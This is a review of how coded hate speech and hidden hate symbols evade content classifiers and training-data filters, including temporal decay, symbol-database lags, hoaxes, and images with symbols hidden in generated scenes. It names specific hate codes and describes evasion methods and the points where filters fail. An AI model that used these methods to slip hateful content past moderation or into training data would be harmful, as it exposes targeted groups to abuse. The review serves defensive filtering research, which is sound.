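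Some writers keep a hateful story and change only the name of the target. Risius (2024), in *Substitution*, describes posts on X that repeated well-known antisemitic conspiracy theories but named "the Chinese" as the culprits. One post, about control of the music industry, had millions of views. Replies showed that many readers recognized the code. Some asked whether "Chinese" stood for "Jewish", and one put triple parentheses around "the Chinese". Others took the post literally and complained that the singer in the attached photo was Korean.

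Risius is mainly concerned with platforms, where a classifier tuned to attacks on Jews may miss such a post. A training-data filter has a slightly easier task because it doesn't need to identify the target. Removing the post as hostile to Chinese people would still keep it out of the training data. Risius gives examples but no counts, so it is unclear how common the practice is. It is also unclear whether the posters chose "Chinese" because they thought detectors were less sensitive to it or because they found the mismatch funny.

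### How quickly a fixed classifier decays

If codes and topics change, a classifier that stays the same should get worse. Researchers can easily miss this because they usually test on a random part of the data they collected, so the test posts come from the same months as the training posts and share their slang and news stories. A time-ordered split, which trains on earlier posts and tests on later ones, is closer to what a classifier faces in use. *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (2025) recommends testing on new or future samples for this reason.

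Justen and colleagues compared the two methods on 256,173 comments that readers submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had rejected 16,850 of them. They trained one classifier on comments from the whole period and another on the same number of comments from the first year only, then tested both on other comments from the last eight months. The first classifier had an F1 score of 0.632 and the second 0.590. The gap grew from about 0.04 in November 2019 to about 0.10 in June 2020.

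They then divided the data into five blocks of four months, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 when the test block came later than the training block. An earlier Italian study by Florio and colleagues, which Justen and colleagues summarise, found similar losses. It trained two classifiers on tweets from 2015 to 2017, and their F1 scores fell by 0.23 and 0.28 over six months of test data from 2018 and 2019. *HALTT* (2026), which introduces a historical lexicon of hateful terms, also describes sharp drops on data distant in time as a consistent finding.

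In the German experiment, performance fell most sharply with the COVID-19 pandemic, when words such as "corona" and "lockdown" became common in comments. Hate codes had little to do with the result. The classifiers used only the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs, so a term outside that set had no effect on the score. A modern language model would not have this limitation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary news can make a simple classifier perform worse within months, but it does not measure the effect of coded hate.

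In its tests, classifiers trained on later comments did almost as well on earlier ones, which is encouraging for training-data filters. A developer who trains a filter in 2026 and applies it to web pages from the past ten years is also going from newer text to older for nearly all of the data. But this result may not hold generally. *ParsHate* (2026) studied Persian posts from 2013 to 2022 and found that models trained on recent posts did worse on the early years. Training on all the years together gave steadier results, so a developer should probably keep old examples when adding new ones.

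*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 newer models, including GPT-4o, on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 posts to 0.60 for 2022 posts. Its training data ran to October 2023, so it should have had some information about the whole period. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations, for which they have seen more examples. "Gammon", for instance, meant ham long before it became a political insult.

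Much of the fall probably happened because hateful posts became a smaller share of the sample. One small model in the test, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts every year, apparently because it labelled everything harmless. Its score on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83, as it would if the hateful share had dropped from about 50% to about 29%. When hateful posts are rarer, false alarms make up more of what a model flags, so F1 falls even if the model is as good as before. If GPT-4o had kept the hit rate and false-alarm rate implied by its 2017 scores, it would have scored about 0.63 on the 2022 posts, which leaves a real decline of only about 0.03.

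A second experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues avoids this problem. They took 341 Reddit sentences and replaced one word in each with a word of similar meaning that was either recently coined or used in a recent sense. A reliable model should give both versions the same label. Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Perspective, which was the most accurate on these sentences, did so in only 2.9%. The models changed labels most often for words built out of existing ones, such as "doomscrolling". So new forms can mislead both classifiers and word lists, even when nobody means them as a disguise.

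The researchers also checked whether scores on four fixed benchmarks predicted the year-by-year scores. The correlations were weakly negative, between −0.15 and −0.28, and with so few models, the uncertainty ranges all included zero. A high score on a fixed benchmark is therefore little evidence of how well a filter will do on posts from other years.

Adversarial training is meant to make a classifier harder to fool. Developers alter texts to mislead it, then add the altered texts to its training data. *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining* (Omar and Mohaisen, 2022) reports a test of this method on three classifiers. The best of them, based on Google's BERT model, was right about 93% of the time on a set of tweets. Its accuracy fell to 13% when software altered the tweets in this way, and adversarial training brought it back up to 78%. On altered tweets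 from two other datasets, the retraining raised accuracy only from 13% to 22% and from 8% to 17%.

Omar and Mohaisen's experiment shows that training against one set of disguises may give little protection on different material. They conclude more broadly that the benefit of adversarial training is temporary, but they simulated the passage of time by switching datasets, and the tweets they used for retraining came from a test of irony. The Reddit test also supports the narrower finding. It included four versions of one classifier that had gone through successive rounds of training on examples people wrote to fool it, and the version from the first round had the highest average score across the years.

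### Whom the change is adversarial to

A change in a code is adversarial to a system if people make it to defeat that system. Hate codes change for three reasons. In ordinary change, people alter their language for reasons unrelated to any filter, such as humour, fashion, news or a wish to belong. In evasive change, they are trying to get past platform moderation. In poisoning-driven change, someone chooses the wording to get past a training-data filter.

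Ordinary change could account for most of what these studies describe. 4chan users coined "goyslop" on a site where they throw open slurs at one another and have little need of disguise. Benzoni calls the spread of such words ordinary diffusion of slang, except that these words contain a conspiracy theory. The largest trend in VOX-Pol's study was jokes about a mythical Aryan civilisation inside a hollow earth. Much of the pleasure, according to the study, similarly comes from inventing ever more absurd versions that outsiders can't follow. ADL also notes that some coded content is meant for people who already share the ideas.

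Even the Instagram data are consistent with this reading. Stewart and colleagues found that newcomers, with less than ten weeks in the community, used the most heavily altered tags and then moved back towards standard spelling. Newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged, or to claim a tag of their own. They may also have been banned members who returned under new names and were more careful the second time. Stewart and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. Posts with more heavily altered tags got slightly more likes, which gave people a reason other than evasion to use them.

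The objection is right about motives, so not every new code should be treated as a countermove. But the Twitter comparison is hard to explain by fashion alone, at least for the heavily altered tags. Motives also overlap. A juice box emoji that stands for "Jews" can both amuse insiders and get a post past a moderator, and the filter misses the post whatever the writer's motive was.

The motive matters more for what happens after a developer improves the filter. Platform users notice when a hashtag stops returning results or a post disappears, and they can try another spelling the same day. A training-data filter gives them no such signal, and few would have a reason to care if it did. Improving a training-data filter therefore shouldn't cause most communities to change their codes, so the developer only has to keep up with changes that happen anyway.

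Platform moderation still has the side effect of making hateful messages harder to filter out of training data. Suppose people post 1,000 hateful messages on a site, 800 of them open and 200 coded, and the site removes 90% of the open ones and 10% of the coded ones. A crawler then finds 80 open messages and 180 coded ones. A training-data filter with the same success rates would have removed 74% of the original 1,000, but it removes only 35% of the 260 that remain. If the filter used the same classifier and threshold as the site, it would remove none of them. This effect is much weaker on a forum with little moderation, where the crawled text still contains plenty of open slurs.

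When ordinary hate codes slip through a training-data filter, this is leakage, since their writers were only trying to get past a moderator or amuse their friends. Poisoners try to get past the filter itself. They can choose wording to evade a published filter, and they may not need any human reader to understand it, as long as the model learns from it. They also have a reason to respond when a developer publicly describes an improved filter, while most users of hate codes would never notice the description.

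## Symbol databases and word lists: late entries, false alarms and hoaxes

For a developer who wants a filter to recognise hate codes, the obvious sources are the symbol databases that anti-extremism organisations publish. These are reference works written for human readers. ADL started its own, Hate on Display, in 2000 to help police officers, teachers and the public recognise signs that extremists may be present.

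An entry in a symbol database usually covers what a symbol looks like, what it means to the people who use it, where it appears and when it is harmless. For example, ADL's *Hate on Display Hate Symbols Database* has an entry on "Never Lose Your Smile", a slogan that white supremacists combine with the Totenkopf, a skull emblem the Nazis used. Most versions show only the bottom half of the skull, which hides what it is, and extremists have sold clothing with the design on major internet platforms without triggering moderation. ADL adds that white supremacists probably borrowed the idea from older, harmless designs. The slogan isn't hateful next to an ordinary skull or a clown, and on its own it should count as hateful only in a clearly white supremacist context.

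A word list contains only the slogan, so a filter that used the list would remove a dentist's advertisement along with the neo-Nazi's shop page. Filtering on other entries would wrongly remove far more text. The database includes "100%", which some white supremacists use as shorthand for "100% white", and the mathematical sign "≠", which some use to claim that races are unequal. ADL tells readers to evaluate every symbol in context, which a string match can't do.

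A rule based on a listed code can also miss variants of that code. In a comment to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ADL (2025) described a Facebook profile whose owner claimed a net worth between $1352 and $1488. White supremacists commonly use both numbers as codes, written 13/52 and 14/88, but no automated detector had caught the profile. A rule that also matched the numbers without the slash would have caught it, but would also have flagged ordinary prices and medieval dates.

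### Who keeps the lists

ADL's Hate on Display database grew from 214 entries in September 2019, according to WHYY's *The 'OK' hand gesture is now listed as a symbol of hate*, to 233 in November 2026. ADL now also has a separate resource on coded hate, which a developer who copied only the main database would miss. The database shows no date for its latest update, but it includes paraglider images that celebrate the Hamas attack on Israel, so ADL has added to it since October 2023.

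The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE), another American organisation, covers more countries. Its *Global Extremist Symbols Database* accepts submissions from the public, and GPAHE promises regular updates but does not give the date of the last one. In 2025, GPAHE's *Trump Administration Abandoning Efforts to Combat White Supremacist and Far-Right Terrorism* put the database's total at nearly 1,000 symbols, about four times as many as Hate on Display, and listed technology platforms among its users.

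Outside the United States, the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, based in the Netherlands, publishes a glossary of symbols found in its investigations, including some that are little known outside one country or region. Germany's domestic intelligence services also publish guides. The federal service's 71-page brochure, Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz's *Rechtsextremismus* (2022), is dated September 2022. The state of Saxony-Anhalt released the fourth edition of its guide in May 2026, five years after the third. The state's interior ministry explained in Ministerium für Inneres und Sport Sachsen-Anhalt's *Neuauflage der Handreichung Kennzeichen des Rechtsextremismus veröffentlicht* (2026) that a new edition was necessary because many groups, symbols and codes had become relevant since 2021. A code that appeared just after the third edition was therefore missing from the guide for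 about five years.

### Three listing lags

The triple parentheses, Pepe the Frog and the OK hand sign all entered Hate on Display on known dates, but it is harder to say when each became a hate code.

Mic's *The Neo-Nazi (((Echoes))) Symbol Is Officially Hate Speech* traces the parentheses to a 2014 episode of the podcast The Daily Shoah. ADL's announcement came on 6 June 2016, between 17 and 29 months later, depending on the month of the episode. But in its entry on the symbol, ADL describes its use as relatively uncommon until the spring of 2016, when antisemites began putting it in replies to Jewish journalists. Counted from that spring, the lag was three months at most.

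Pepe is a cartoon frog that began as a harmless internet meme. ADL (2016) announced his entry in its symbol database on 27 September 2016. It said that hateful versions had emerged as the meme spread on 4chan, 8chan and Reddit, and had multiplied "in recent weeks". The announcement doesn't date the first hateful version, so the full lag between that version and the entry is unknown.

The OK sign took the longest to be listed. A hoax on 4chan presented it as a white supremacist signal in February 2017, and ADL added it 31 months later, on 26 September 2019. The starting date for that count is uncertain, because the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), an American civil rights organisation, reports that a far-right commentator had adopted the gesture by 2015.

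ADL's *How the "OK" Symbol Became a Popular Trolling Gesture* (2017, updated September 2018) concluded that people on the right mostly used the gesture to provoke their opponents. Some white supremacists used it among themselves, but generally as a joke. By the time ADL's *"OK" and Other Alt Right Memes and Slogans* (2019) announced the sign's entry, ADL had found sincere use in some circles, and the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, had made the sign in court that March.

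| Code | First documented use | Wider or sincere hateful use | Entry announced | Lag from first use | Lag from wider or sincere use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple parentheses | 2014 | Spring 2016 | 6 June 2016 | 17 to 29 months | Up to 3 months |
| Pepe the Frog | No date for first hateful use | Weeks before the entry | 27 September 2016 | Unknown | Weeks |
| OK hand sign | February 2017, as a hoax | By March 2019 | 26 September 2019 | 31 months | About 6 months |

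ADL was fairly quick to list a code once many people used it or meant it sincerely. Most of the delay came earlier, when the code was rare or few of its users meant it.

ADL deliberately waits before adding new symbols to its database. Mark Pitcavage, a researcher at ADL, explained in 2017 that most hate symbols take months or even years to gain acceptance, including those that start online, and advised scepticism towards anyone who presents a big new one. Some symbols disappear quickly, so ADL gives priority to those that last and those that spread from the internet to the physical world. Mistakes could also do harm, because ADL distributes a printed version of the database to local police, and an officer who relied on a premature entry might mistake a teenager's hand gesture for a sign of extremism.

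Developers could reasonably add terms to a training-data filter on weaker evidence than ADL requires, because a wrong entry removes some harmless pages but doesn't accuse anyone. This would shorten the delay in adding new codes, but it would also remove the waiting period that protects ADL from hoaxes.

Another drawback of late entries is that harmless uses may outnumber hateful ones by the time a code is listed. After news coverage in 2016, thousands of people adopted the triple parentheses in solidarity, and ADL describes this use as much larger than the original one. According to ADL's entry on Pepe the Frog, quoted in WGBH's *Et tu, Pepe?* (2016), most uses of the character had been, and continued to be, free of bigotry.

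### When a list disappears

ADL also used to publish the Glossary of Extremism and Hate, which had over 1,000 entries on extremist groups, movements and ideas. It deleted the whole glossary on 30 September 2025. Earlier that month, a gunman had killed Charlie Kirk, the founder of the conservative student organisation Turning Point USA, and social media posts then drew attention to the glossary's entry on Turning Point USA. According to Jewish Insider's *ADL deletes Glossary of Extremism under pressure from conservatives*, Elon Musk, Donald Trump Jr. and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, were among those who accused ADL of portraying it as extremist. Luna wrote that ADL seemed to label people a hate group if it disagreed with them.

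ADL replied that Turning Point USA was not an extremist group and that its inclusion in the glossary had never implied that it was. JTA's *ADL deletes 'Glossary of Extremism and Hate' amid flurry of right-wing criticism* reports that the entry said both that the organisation said it rejected white nationalism and that it attracted white nationalists. Musk then posted a screenshot of the entry on Christian Identity, a small extremist movement distinct from Christianity, and called ADL a hate group that "hates Christians". ADL had deleted the glossary by the next day.

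ADL said it deleted the glossary because a growing number of entries were out of date and people had intentionally misrepresented and misused others. Outdated entries are plausible in a collection that large, but they are a reason to revise or remove those entries and keep the rest. Researchers and journalists, who had widely cited the glossary according to JTA, lost the current entries along with the outdated ones. Betar US, a far-right Jewish group that ADL had added to the glossary that February, praised the deletion.

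Hate on Display was still online in November 2026. GPAHE's database had a similar setback in early 2025, when it disappeared from a digital library that the US Department of Homeland Security runs for public officials. GPAHE filed a freedom of information request asking why, but had received no answer when it reported the removal. The database remained available from GPAHE.

A publisher can therefore withdraw a list that a filter depends on, for reasons unrelated to the filter. If the developer's software downloads the list before each run, the filter loses the entries. A saved copy keeps working, but it receives no new codes, and nobody corrects the outdated entries ADL complained about. Developers can reduce the risk by combining several lists and recording the source and date of every entry. The political dispute is harder to avoid, because a developer who adopts a contested list has to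 defend its contents or decide which entries to drop.

### From symbol to rule

Meta keeps its own list of hate symbols and has declined to publish the list of organisations and ideologies behind it, partly because publication could help people evade enforcement. *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (Oversight Board, 2025) describes how the company turns symbols into rules.

Meta treats a very short list of notorious symbols as violations in themselves. A much larger set mostly appears in hateful contexts, including the kolovrat, a type of swastika with a long history in Eastern Europe. Meta removes these symbols unless a post clearly uses them for something acceptable, such as political discussion. A few others are also common in harmless posts, so Meta's specialists assess the context. One of these is the odal rune (also called othala), a letter the Nazis adopted from an ancient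 European alphabet.

These decisions require estimating how often people use a symbol innocently. ADL opposed a universal ban on the odal rune because harmless uses are more common than hateful ones. It could not tell whether harmless or hateful uses of the kolovrat were more common in Eastern Europe, where the symbol is mostly used, but Meta still removes the kolovrat by default.

The board was concerned that Meta might be removing too many harmless posts and found that the company did not collect detailed enough data to tell. Meta had never completed a systematic audit of the notorious symbols or of those it assesses in context. The board recommended regular audits and a system to detect sudden rises in wrongful removals. Meta agreed in its *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) to assess whether such audits were feasible. It already had software that flags stored images when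 they start matching large numbers of harmless posts.

Training-data filters have fewer safeguards. A developer can't send billions of documents to specialists, and people don't know to appeal when a filter removes their pages. Mistakes usually go unnoticed unless someone audits the filter.

### Whose text and images the filters remove

In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited the word list used to filter Google's C4 dataset. They found that the list was more likely to remove documents that mentioned marginalised groups, especially gay, lesbian or bisexual people.

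Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) did a similar audit for images in *Who's in and who's out?*. They studied DataComp, a public benchmark for building image datasets. Its developers had filtered it with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches its image. The researchers repeated the filtering on 12.8 million captioned images, keeping the best-scoring 30% as the developers had, and compared the kept set with the original.

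English made up 35.5% of the captions, and 48% of the English captions passed. Since 30% of all captions passed, the rate for the other languages must have been about 20%, and the English share must have risen to roughly 57%. The researchers also used face-analysis software to find about 11,000 images with a single face. The software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" were much less likely to pass than captions with other identity words.

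The labels are rough, because software inferred people's gender from their faces and simple keyword searches identified the groups. Some websites also have more accurate captions than others, which may explain part of the pattern. But the gaps exist in the resulting dataset whatever their cause.

CLIP filtering has no list of forbidden words and isn't meant to detect hate, yet it disadvantaged some of the same groups as the C4 word list. Replacing a word list with a model therefore doesn't necessarily stop filtering from disadvantaging these groups. Hong and colleagues also found that large numbers of images from sexually explicit websites had passed both CLIP and a separate filter for such material.

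False alarms are a particular risk with lists of hate codes, because the people a code targets have good reason to write about it. A filter that removes every page containing the code also removes pages where they report harassment or explain the code to others.

### Hoaxes

Some people try to cause false alarms. In February 2017, an anonymous 4chan user announced "Operation O-KKK" and urged others to flood social media with the claim that the OK sign stood for white supremacy. A graphic showed how the fingers could form the letters W and P. Participants set up fake email and Twitter accounts and sent the story to journalists and civil rights organisations. The campaign faded after a few days, then resumed in late April and spread widely.

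Other hoaxes claimed that white supremacists drank milk to celebrate racial purity or that they had adopted a polar bear emoji from the messaging app Kik. Several media websites believed the milk claim. By 2018, ADL was also receiving emails that presented the rainbow flag as a new hate symbol.

ADL's account suggests that the hoaxers wanted to make liberals look foolish, not that they had training data in mind. But a developer who believed the claim about the rainbow flag and added its emoji to a word list would remove more text by and about LGBTQ people, whom existing filters already disadvantage. Both ADL and GPAHE invite the public to submit symbols, and the people who check the submissions protect the databases from hoaxes. A system that automatically added new codes from social media would lack that protection. The milk story shows that waiting for press coverage before adding a code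 wouldn't be enough.

A hoax can create the code it describes, so rejecting every hoax permanently doesn't work either. People on the right began using the OK sign because of the attention, and some white supremacists eventually used it sincerely. A developer who correctly dismissed the hoax in 2017 would have had to reconsider by 2019. Even then, the sign remained a poor basis for removal. ADL cautioned in *Okay Hand Gesture (Symbol)*, an entry from the deleted glossary, that most uses were not white supremacist.

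In a 2016 campaign on 4chan, participants used the names of technology companies, including Google, as slurs for ethnic and religious groups. The hateful meaning was real this time, so checking whether the report was true would not have helped. A filter based on a word list could have removed the slurs only by also removing an enormous number of pages about the companies.

Adding every reported code would therefore remove many harmless pages, and it would be easy to abuse because a hoaxer can invent another code in a few minutes. Suppose a developer adds 200 codes, each of which appears on 0.05% of web pages, almost always harmlessly. If the codes rarely appear on the same page, the filter removes nearly 10% of the pages to catch a small number of hateful ones.

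A more promising use of a list is to have a model check each match, as GPT-4 did for Kruk and colleagues. A good database entry describes both the hidden meaning of a term and its harmless uses, so a developer could give the model the whole entry. A hoax would then mostly waste computing time, since the model could keep the harmless pages. But for a term as common as "Google" or "100%", the model would have to process a sizeable part of the web.

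## Images that hide or imply hateful meaning

A text filter can at least find every occurrence of a listed term, but an image filter has to recognise a symbol that can appear in any size, colour or drawing style before anything can judge its context. The difficulty depends on how the image conveys the hateful meaning. The easiest case is a known symbol shown openly, such as a swastika on a flag. Someone may instead alter a known symbol, as with the half-hidden skull of "Never Lose Your Smile", or add a caption that makes a harmless picture hateful. Image generators have also made it easy to hide a symbol in a scene, where the outlines of trees or buildings form its shape and a viewer may notice it only from a distance. Pictures that use any of these last three methods are called evasive imagery.

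### Symbols shown openly

*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Google Research, listed checks for developers who want to know how a dataset represents people, and rated the effort each would take. Most needed little effort, including searches for faces and for sexual images, because suitable software existed. The check for hateful symbols in images was rated "Not yet possible by automated methods". OpenAI reported in the same year that it had filtered some hate symbols out of DALL·E 3's training images, so partial removal was evidently possible. But no reliable tool could measure what share of a dataset's images showed a known hate symbol.

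Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have since closed much of this gap. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on 39 plain images of hate symbols, including the swastika, the SS bolts and the Confederate flag. Google's Gemini 2 flagged 35 of the 39. GPT-4o flagged all of them, but its score means little because the researchers had used GPT-4o to choose the images from a collection of 45, dropping the six it did not consider hateful or sensitive. Its rate on the full collection was about 87%.

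Six dedicated moderation classifiers did much worse on the same 39 images. OpenAI's Omni flagged only one of them (2.6%), and three others flagged fewer than a quarter. The best, an open classifier called Q16, flagged 84.6%. A filter built on any one of the four weakest classifiers would have kept most of the symbols, although nobody had disguised them.

One classifier missed 38 of the 39 images, too many to be explained by a few ambiguous symbols. Some misses are defensible, since the set includes Pepe the Frog, whose harmless uses outnumber the hateful ones. Omni and Q16 have no separate category for hateful images, so the researchers counted any "unsafe" label from them as a success.

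### Variants of known images

People make variants of a hateful image by merging it with other pictures or by adding new text. *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* (2018) documents this for the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature that was common on 4chan and the social network Gab. Users worked the caricature into well-known memes that had nothing to do with Jews. The researchers used software to group similar-looking images and counted only the groups that unambiguously showed the Happy Merchant. Variants inside other memes were harder to assess, so the counts are a lower bound.

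A training-data filter that compares images with stored copies can catch a copy that someone has resized or saved again, but it may miss a hateful caricature's features when they are blended into a popular meme. Loosening the match doesn't help much, because the blended image may resemble the meme more closely than it resembles the caricature. A filter loose enough to catch the blended image would then also remove the harmless meme.

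*Evolver* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that this constant blending makes detectors obsolete if they depend on extensive training. Its method searches for older memes related to a new one and gives them to a multimodal model as context, so the model can work out what the new meme builds on. This improved existing models on three public datasets. Because the datasets are fixed collections, the gain doesn't show how well the method copes with memes that appear after a developer has set it up.

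### Harmless pictures with hateful captions

A caption and a picture can each be harmless but form an insult together. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "love the way you smell today", which is a compliment above a picture of roses but mean above a picture of a skunk. The same skunk picture is harmless if the text says only that skunks have a particular smell.

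Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a dataset of 10,000 memes on this principle. They started from memes in public social media groups, and trained annotators rebuilt them with licensed stock photos that preserved the original meaning. For each hateful meme, the annotators then looked for a replacement picture and a replacement text that would make it harmless. These "benign confounders" make up 40% of the test set. A classifier that flags memes for containing a certain word or kind of picture would get many of them wrong, because the same word or picture appears in both hateful and harmless memes.

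Half of the test memes are hateful, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Classifiers that used only the picture were right about 53% of the time, and one that used only the text was right 62.8% of the time. The best model that used both picture and text reached 69.5%, compared with 84.7% for trained people who had not seen the memes before.

The best 2020 model had an AUROC of about 75, meaning it would rank a random hateful meme above a random harmless one about 75% of the time. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUROC of 87.0 for a system that compares a new meme with stored examples. A developer can update the system by adding examples, without retraining it.

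The benchmark is narrower than its name suggests. The annotators discarded memes with slurs, and replacing the original pictures with stock photos removed most of the visual codes that a real meme might contain. A high score shows that a model can combine a picture with a caption, but is little evidence of whether it would recognise a hate symbol.

### What an image filter leaves in the captions

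Image generators learn from pairs of images and captions, so a developer who checks only the images can miss hateful captions. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) measured hateful content in the captions of two public datasets of web images, LAION-400M and the larger LAION-2B-en. The researchers took 100,000 captions from each of the datasets' 160 files, 16 million in all, and ran them through software that detects racism and misogyny.

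The share of captions that the software flagged rose by about 15%, from 0.298% in the smaller dataset to 0.344% in the larger one. Birhane and colleagues give a more cautious figure of nearly 12%, which compares the top of the first estimate's margin of error with the bottom of the second's. They estimate that the larger dataset has around 8 million such captions.

Birhane and colleagues attribute the rise to scale, but the datasets were also filtered differently. LAION's developers used CLIP to remove images whose captions matched them poorly, and they relaxed the threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, and also mention that the larger crawl may have included worse parts of the web. The audit is therefore good evidence that the larger dataset was worse, but weaker evidence that its size was the cause.

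LAION also supplies a safety score for each image, which a classifier computes from the image alone, and recommends discarding images that score 0.5 or more. The software rated about 6% of the captions as hateful among the images this filter would discard, compared with 0.24% among those it would keep. The filter helps, but it discards so few images that, at these rates, roughly two thirds of the hateful captions would remain. When the researchers looked through the pairs by hand, they found inoffensive pictures with captions about sexual violence against women.

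The software makes mistakes. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a caption complaining about government spending on illegal immigrants, which many people would call a political headline. It probably also missed coded captions, for the same reasons any text classifier would. The comparison between the two datasets is more reliable than the rates themselves because the same errors affect both.

Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering text and images at the same time, which would catch a violent caption beside an ordinary photograph. But if one filter checked the picture and another checked the words, a meme like the one with the skunk would still get through, because neither filter would flag its part. Catching it requires a model that evaluates the picture and words together.

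### Symbols hidden in a scene

For the main part of *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, with an add-on that makes a generated scene follow the shapes in another picture. They combined 62 hateful messages (23 slurs or phrases and the 39 symbol images) with 30 descriptions of ordinary scenes, which gave 1,860 images. Three members of the team checked whether they could see the message in each image. They noticed it immediately in 1,031 images and only after blurring or shrinking the picture in another 540. These 1,571 images, 84.5% of the total, became the test set, and the other 289 were counted as failures. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker would have blocked only 3.0% of all the generated images.

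The table compares detection of the symbols in plain view and inside scenes. For the three vision-language models in the last rows, the second column gives the better result of two prompting methods.

| Tool | Symbols shown openly | Symbols hidden in scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| Microsoft, multimodal moderation | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 23.1% | 3.6% |
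| Google SafeSearch | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft, image moderation | 12.8% | 0.9% |
| OpenAI Omni | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 89.7% | 4.3% |
| LLaVA-Next | 43.6% | 9.0% |

Q16's 24.5% was the best result for any classifier. The best result for a vision-language model was 10.2%, from the open model LLaVA-Next on hidden slurs and phrases. Even these figures may overstate the tools' ability, because the test set contained only hateful images and a tool that flagged images at random would also have scored some successes. When the researchers asked LLaVA-Next to identify the hidden message, it got 1.5% of the slurs and phrases right and 0.2% of the symbols, which suggests that many of its detections were lucky guesses.

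In most of the images that the tools missed, the message was easy for the annotators to see. GPT-4o flagged 4.0% of the scenes in which the annotators spotted a symbol at once. But the annotators knew which messages to look for, so casual viewers might have noticed fewer.

Several of the models recognised most of the same hate symbols in plain view, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. The models also failed with harmless content. The best one named a single digit hidden in a scene 9.5% of the time. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025) likewise examines failures of perception in models including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini.

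Qu and colleagues trace the failure to the part of the model that converts an image into numbers. In many of the tools they tested, including Q16 and LLaVA-Next, this part is CLIP. They found that CLIP gave similar numbers to images with the same scene, whatever message the scene contained. CLIP learned from web captions, which usually describe the most obvious thing in a picture.

Hidden symbols would also be a problem for the CLIP filters that many image datasets use. If somebody posted one of these pictures with a caption such as "a ruined building at sunset", CLIP would probably score the caption as a good match, and the filter would keep the picture because the symbol wouldn't count against it.

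### Comparing several views of an image

Squinting at an image or stepping back from it can reveal a hidden shape, because the details blur and the large outlines remain. Qu and colleagues did something similar with software by blurring the images and increasing their contrast, which raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. But this result again comes only from hateful images, and the same treatment might also make a tool flag more harmless ones.

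Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, tested for false alarms by adding scenes that hid harmless digits. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful images a tool flags and the share of harmless images it passes. A tool that flags everything gets 50%. Methods that applied one fixed transformation to every image reached at most about 60%, because false alarms offset much of their gain in detection.

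Their own method, Adaptive View Retrieval, produces seven versions of each image. One is the original, and the others increase the contrast, trace the edges, separate the foreground from the background in three ways, or blur the fine detail. The method does the same to every entry in a library of templates, which are plain pictures of known slurs, symbols and digits. CLIP converts all these versions into lists of numbers, and the method compares each version of the image with the matching version of each template:

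$$S_j(x) = \tau \sum_{k=1}^{7} \alpha_k(x)\,\langle z_x^{(k)}, z_j^{(k)} \rangle$$

Here $S_j(x)$ is the score for template $j$ and image $x$. The product in angle brackets measures how similar their $k$-th versions are, and $\tau$ is a scaling factor. A small trained network chooses the weight $\alpha_k(x)$, which sets how much version $k$ counts for image $x$. The network gives the blurred version most of the weight for hidden words, and gives the foreground versions more weight for clearly visible symbols. The template with the highest score is the method's prediction of what the image hides.

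Adaptive View Retrieval had a balanced accuracy of 93.2%, compared with 79.5% for a version that Chen and Soydaner trained on the original view alone. It flagged 95.9% of the hateful images and passed 90.6% of the digits. Most of the gain came from using several views. A version that weighted all seven equally reached 89.1%. Choosing the weights for each image added only four points, not much more than the variation between training runs.

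The library makes the method attractive for codes that keep changing. An ordinary classifier stores what it has learned about each symbol in its weights, so a developer has to retrain it before it can name a new one. With a library, the developer adds a picture of the new symbol, and the software prepares its seven versions and includes the symbol in the next comparison. This works without retraining because the comparison measures similarity and doesn't depend on a fixed set of symbols.

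For the same reason, the method can't identify a symbol that nobody has added to its templates. It always picks the best match, so it would match an unlisted symbol to whichever listed symbol, word or digit looks most like it. It can also mismatch listed symbols. In one test image, it matched a faint hate symbol to a digit and passed the image as harmless.

Adding a template to the library lets the method name a new symbol, but may not change whether it flags the image. A separate component decides whether an image is harmful. Chen and Soydaner trained it on labelled examples, and it doesn't use the template that the search has found. The 93.2% measures this component's decisions. Chen and Soydaner report that performance drops on families of symbols that were absent from training. A developer could reduce the problem by removing every image that closely matches a hateful template, though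 that would be a different method from the one they tested.

False alarms would also be a serious problem at the scale of a training dataset. If one million images included 100 hateful illusions and the test's error rates held, the method would find 96 of the illusions but also remove about 94,000 harmless images. The error rate on ordinary photographs could be very different, because all the harmless images in the test had a digit hidden in them. A developer would need to measure that rate before using the method as a filter.

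### Finding a shape without a library

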